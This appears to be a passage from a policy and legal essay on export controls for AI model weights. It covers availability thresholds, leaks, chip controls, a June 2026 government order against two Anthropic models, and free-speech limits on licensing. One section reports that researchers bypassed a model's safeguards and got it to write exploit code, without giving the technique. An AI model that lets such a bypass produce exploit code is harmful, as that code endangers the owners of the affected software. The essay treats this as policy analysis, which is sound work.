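The gpt-oss case is documented evidence that other companies' open models can influence a release, but weaker evidence that OpenAI released gpt-oss because others had gone first. Competition may have prompted the project more than risk analysis did. In January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told Reddit users that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy.

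Anthropic's February 2026 revision comes closest to a company relaxing a safeguard because of its rivals. Kaplan gave competitors' progress as a reason, but he meant the race in general, and Anthropic gave up a promise about future models. It did not remove a protection from a particular model because another company had released something comparable.

If OpenAI used its clause, it would have to say so publicly. Its September 2026 announcement about Astra instead described stronger safeguards for the model.

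In these three cases, rivals affected what a company did or promised, which is the private counterpart of rule-setting power. An incentive effect would require a company to release a model partly to loosen someone's safeguards, perhaps its own. OpenAI could in principle gain this way, since gpt-oss is now part of the baseline for its next open model. Wallace and colleagues mention no such motive, and a company that writes its own policy can more easily rewrite it.

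## Rules that leaks and releases would not automatically relax

After a rival's release, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless its managers decide to lower them. The January 2025 rule required no such decision, but a government could write an export rule that does, or one that ignores availability altogether. The leaker, the foreign developer and the domestic first mover from the earlier model are test cases for five possible designs. The first mover is the American company that would lose $4 million by publishing Heron, its efficient model, but would gain $6 million because publication frees its better model, Birch, for export.

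| Design | Would a leak free other companies' models? | Would a foreign release? | Would publishing Heron free Birch? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only authorised publication | No | Yes, if the owner's consent is enough | Yes, if the owner's consent is enough | Disputes over who authorised what |
| Let officials decide | Only if they agree | Only if they agree | Only if they agree | Delay and lobbying |
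| Fix limits by dangerous capability | No | No | No | Licences for models weaker than free ones |
| Control chips and hosted computing | No | No | No | Burdens on harmless users; small models escape |
| Control named models by order | No | No | No | Sudden and possibly arbitrary decisions |

### Counting only authorised publication

The smallest change to the 2025 rule would be to keep the moving threshold but ignore leaked models when setting it. This would do little to discourage the engineer in the earlier example, who was going to keep quiet anyway. But it would remove the engineer's power to set the rule, because a leak would no longer decontrol anyone else's model.

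The effect on the other two depends on whose authorisation counts. If the owner's consent is enough, nothing changes for them, because both own what they publish, and the first mover still ends up $2 million ahead. If the American government has to consent, as the State Department proposed for weapons data in 2015, neither can move the threshold alone. But officials would then be deciding what to decontrol, so decontrol would no longer depend on availability alone.

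Even the owner's consent can be hard to establish. Mistral did not demand the removal of its leaked "miqu" model, and an exporter who wanted a higher threshold would argue that this was consent. Distillation raises a similar problem, because if officials treated models distilled from American ones without permission as unauthorised, they would have to work out which Chinese models to exclude. The developers would be unlikely to volunteer the evidence.

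A rule of this kind could allow anyone to use and share leaked weights without letting the leak raise the threshold for other models. In the 2023 example, GPT-3 would have stayed controlled for four and a half months longer. That seems tolerable, but if someone leaked a model far ahead of all the open ones, comparable models could stay controlled for much longer even though anyone could use the leaked one.

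### Letting officials decide

American law has long included a procedure for this, called the foreign availability test. The Export Administration Act of 1979, as later amended, required the Secretary of Commerce to drop a national security licence requirement if the controlled countries could in fact get comparable goods from foreign sources in sufficient quantity. Under Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, comparable quality depends on function, technical approach, performance, maintainability, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control. For a controlled country, a quantity is sufficient if it meets the country's military needs, so that American exports would add little to its military strength.

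The Act gave applicants some advantages. The Secretary had to accept their written claims if reasonable evidence supported them and no reliable evidence contradicted them, and normally had four months to decide. The President could override a finding of availability if decontrol would harm national security, but then had to negotiate with the foreign governments concerned to cut off the supply. The control had to end if the talks had not succeeded within six months, or within eighteen if the President certified to Congress that they were making progress.

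The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced the 1979 Act, kept much less of this. It requires a process for assessing whether comparable foreign items make a control ineffective, and "a mechanism to address that disparity". It sets no deadline. The more detailed procedure remains in Part 768.

Successful claims appear to have been rare, but some have mattered. In July 1989 the Commerce Department decontrolled ordinary desktop computers, over the Defense Department's objection, after finding that the Soviet bloc could get similar machines elsewhere. In 2015 the Commerce Department found that a Chinese company was making machines comparable to American plasma etchers, which carve circuits into chips and which US firms could not freely sell to China. It later dropped the control on those etchers, and in 2023 it imposed new controls on some advanced etching equipment. A foreign producer's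 progress had freed American companies to export, as DeepSeek's would have done under a moving threshold, but only after an American trade association had asked and officials had agreed.

Two parts of the procedure would work differently for model weights. Quantity would hardly matter, because one published file can supply everybody, while a foreign factory may be able to make only twenty machines a year. Negotiations would also achieve less. A foreign government might persuade a manufacturer to stop selling machines, but China could not withdraw DeepSeek's weights from the computers that already hold them, so the talks could at best cover the next release.

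The comparison of quality would be more useful. If officials imposed the control because of biology, they could disregard an open model's strength in coding. The 2025 rule did not allow this because it combined benchmarks into a single aggregate.

For the first mover, the delay alone could remove the incentive. Exporting Birch is worth $500,000 a month for the year after Heron's publication. If officials take four months to decide, the remaining eight months are worth $4 million, which only offsets the $4 million loss from publishing Heron, even if approval is certain. With a 50% chance of refusal, the expected gain falls to $2 million, so the company would lose $2 million on average and keeps Heron closed. A domestic publication might not qualify either, because the test concerns foreign sources, although the company could point to copies on servers abroad.

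The foreign developer would publish as before, but could no longer change American controls without an American decision. But companies with good lobbyists may get faster or more favorable decisions than others, and a slow procedure can keep a pointless control in place. Open models lag closed ones by roughly four months, so an official who takes that long to decide may be comparing two models that already have successors.

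### Fixing limits by dangerous capability

A government could instead control any model that gives serious help with, say, building a biological weapon, whether or not others can already get such help. OpenAI's definition of a High model in biology works like this, because it uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A leak or a foreign release would not change the limit, so publishing Heron would not loosen the controls on Birch.

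As open models improve, a fixed limit covers more closed models that are less capable than the best open one. Suppose the limit is a score of 100 on a test of dangerous biological skills, the best open model scores 92, and open models gain two points a month. They reach the limit after four months. By the end of the year the best one scores 116, and companies still need licences for closed models that score between 100 and 116, although anyone can download a better one. It is odd for a security rule to burden the companies that keep their weights private.

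A fixed limit also fails to stop pre-emptive release if it applies only to closed models. Publishing Heron wouldn't exempt Birch from the limit, but the first mover could still avoid the limit by publishing Birch itself. Giving away its best product would be expensive, but a developer that earns its money from services might do it. To prevent this, the government would have to apply the limit to open releases too.

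MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. American officials could enforce these requirements against American developers, and probably against American websites and cloud companies that offer untested foreign models, but they could not stop a developer in Hangzhou from posting an untested model on a Chinese server.

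There are also practical objections to licensing open models. Just Security points out that export controls would force developers to check each recipient's identity, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. Testing for dangerous capabilities would fit the model-by-model review that Just Security prefers, but someone has to design a good test for each danger and repeat it as attackers learn to get more out of the same weights.

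### Controlling chips and hosted computing

The obvious candidates for Khawam's chokepoints are the chips that train and run models and the data centres that rent out those chips. Having a model's weights doesn't give anyone more chips, so neither a leak nor an open release relaxes controls on chips or data centres. If the government doesn't control weights at all, the first mover has nothing to gain from publishing Heron.

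How much a chip control limits the use of a published model depends on the model's size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, so holding them in memory would require 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing each weight to half a byte would still require 18. A small criminal group would have to rent that hardware from a company, which could check its customers. But LLaMA ran on an ordinary gaming card within days of its leak, so a chip control would not have limited its use.

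Chips are also general-purpose, so a restriction meant to slow one dangerous model slows hospitals, universities and film studios that need the same hardware. Scarce chips may even encourage open release, as they seem to have done in China. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that three years of chip controls may have helped to narrow China's gap by forcing its developers to build cheaper models. The gap has narrowed, but it might have narrowed faster without the controls.

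Controls on hosted computing need a clear legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the government's authority to cover remote access. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 addressed remote access to advanced chips.

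A control on inputs is unaffected by the moving threshold only if its own limits do not depend on what people have published. Some of the January 2025 chip provisions probably had limits that did.

### The June 2026 order against two named models

The government can also control particular models by name instead of using general limits. It first did this on 12 June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Three days earlier, the company had launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

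The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Such notices take effect at once, without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown, in this one it cited the power in the 2018 Act to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners everywhere.

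Officials acted after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported that its researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' disagreement over how serious this was. David Sacks said the weakness enabled a cyber weapon, and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor software flaws.

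Anthropic also argued from availability, although the order contained no availability test. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, said the ability on display was "widely available from other models" and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable had. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and all eight of the other models tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

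These results come from the company that wanted the order lifted. They cover only the behaviour in Amazon's report, so they do not show that other models matched everything Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A government worried about that wider ability could accept all the test results and still want a control.

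The department began lifting the order on 26 June, when it allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees work on it again. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom Miller quotes, based the withdrawal on an evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now" presented. By then Anthropic had added a filter that, in its own tests, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Either the filter or the availability argument could have persuaded officials, but Lutnick's wording fits the filter better.

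No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

An order like this doesn't depend on other companies' releases. The day after the letter arrived, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and Anthropic's legal position did not change. But under section 734.7, if a thief had posted the weights of Mythos 5 online, they would arguably have counted as published and fallen outside the regulations the order relied on. The legal status of other companies' models would not have changed. To close this gap, the government would need an exception like section 734.7(c), which keeps certain gun files controlled after publication.

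The order lasted only eighteen days but did considerable harm. Every customer, Americans included, lost both models because Anthropic could not check nationality. Rozenshtein adds that a control on the weights could have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. He also reports that the government had no plans to control other models of similar cyber ability, which made the order look selective. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Whatever the officials' motives were, people are likely to suspect selective treatment when the government can name one company's product without published criteria.

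Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models, so the same jailbreak will score lower as those tools improve. If officials relied on such a scale when deciding whether to issue an order, an open release could again affect how they treated closed models, though only through their judgment and alongside the other three criteria.

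### The case for keeping an availability test

Critics of a moving threshold still have to explain what controlling a model achieves once everyone can get a better one. Suppose a hospital in Kenya wants to run Alder, which scores 75, on its own computers. The American government refuses a licence, so the hospital downloads Heron, which scores 80. Alder's owner has lost a customer, but the refusal hasn't limited attackers, because they can download Heron too.

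The refusal may have further consequences if the free model is Chinese. Just Security expects that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models whatever Washington does, because they can't afford to train their own or to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. They also interpret GLM-5.2's release as a response to the June order. Z.ai could hardly have built a model overnight, so the order can have influenced little more than its timing and advertising. Most of the rise on OpenRouter probably has other causes, such as price. But customers who have just seen an American model withdrawn have a good reason to want one that nobody can switch off.

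Controls can also hurt the people who protect computer systems, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic described the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine defensive work, and admitted that its new filter would interrupt harmless programming more often. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) therefore recommends a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely, and an end to export controls that don't achieve their aims.

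The argument about defenders is a strong objection to strict controls, but an availability test only partly addresses it. The test lifts controls on a closed model after an equally good one is public, when attackers have that one too. Defenders benefit most from access in the months before then. The June exemption for trusted partners gave some of them early access to Mythos 5, which no release by a competitor would have done.

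Letting officials decide answers these objections best. Officials could decontrol Alder because Heron is public, keep Birch under control because it is better than Heron, and give vetted defenders early access to either. They would need a deadline and a duty to publish their reasons, or the procedure could become as slow and opaque as its critics fear. Counting only authorised publication answers the objections except after a leak. Chip controls don't restrict published files, so they don't push anyone from an American file to a Chinese one, but they do limit what defenders abroad can run. Fixed limits and orders against named models answer the objections only if someone regularly checks whether each control still achieves anything.

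Another response is to improve the models that are freely available. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones. Under a moving threshold, though, a strong American open model would lift controls on closed models just as a Chinese one would.

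### Free speech and licences to publish

The First Amendment becomes a serious obstacle when a rule requires government permission to publish, as a fixed capability limit would if it covered open releases. A rule on when companies may export private copies of closed weights does not restrain publishers, and neither does a rule that only ignores leaked models when setting a threshold.

American courts are particularly suspicious of such prior restraints. In the film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed licensing only with strict safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. If it refuses a license, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must review the refusal promptly.

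Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption export rules depended on whether they had these safeguards. In 1999, two of the three appeals court judges found the rules unconstitutional. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over publishing it, with no firm deadline and no meaningful review by a court. They did not decide that all software is speech, and the court withdrew the opinion before it became a lasting precedent.

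Other appeals courts soon took a similar view of code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that DeCSS, a program for unscrambling DVDs, was speech. It still upheld an order against posting the program because of what it did, so First Amendment protection doesn't guarantee a right to publish.

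The Third Circuit took a narrower approach on 12 February 2026, in Defense Distributed's challenge to a New Jersey law against giving printable-gun files to people without a manufacturer's licence. It held that purely functional code with no expressive use has no First Amendment protection, and that a court can't assume code is expressive. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, lists five things a court must now consider: the code's technical nature, how people use it, who exchanges it, for what purpose, and what message it conveys. The group lost because its complaint contained too little about these, so the court never decided whether New Jersey's law was a prior restraint. A federal trial court in Florida adopted the same test within two weeks. The Supreme Court docketed the petition in August.

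Model weights would probably do worse than source code under this test, because programmers read one another's code but nobody learns an idea by reading billions of numbers. Rozenshtein made this argument in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), before the Third Circuit ruled, and described weights as mainly instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

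An article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to be pure speech themselves. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that people have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a developer makes expressive choices when it selects training data and decides what a model should refuse. These arguments seem stronger for a model's answers than for its weights. But a ban on publishing weights would also stop people from getting answers on their own computers, and researchers study weights to learn how a model works.

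Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It distinguishes a model's output from communication between people, but accepts that some laws about weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

A licensing system with the speech protections that Vagle recommends might follow *Freedman*. The licensing office could have 30 days to test a model before its release, and would then have to approve it or ask a judge to block it. If the office missed its deadline or the judge was unconvinced, the developer could publish the model, and a later ruling for the government would come too late because nobody can recall a released file. Longer deadlines would make mistakes less likely but would also make the system easier to challenge.

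Punishing people for sharing leaked weights raises a further problem, because most of them had no part in the leak. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded telephone call, because he had not taken part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. Weights may not count as speech on a public issue. But a rule that punished everyone who knowingly reposted a leaked model, as the State Department's 2015 proposal would have done for weapons data, could be challenged under *Bartnicki*. A rule that only stops the leak from loosening controls on other models would avoid this problem, because it would not punish anyone for reposting.
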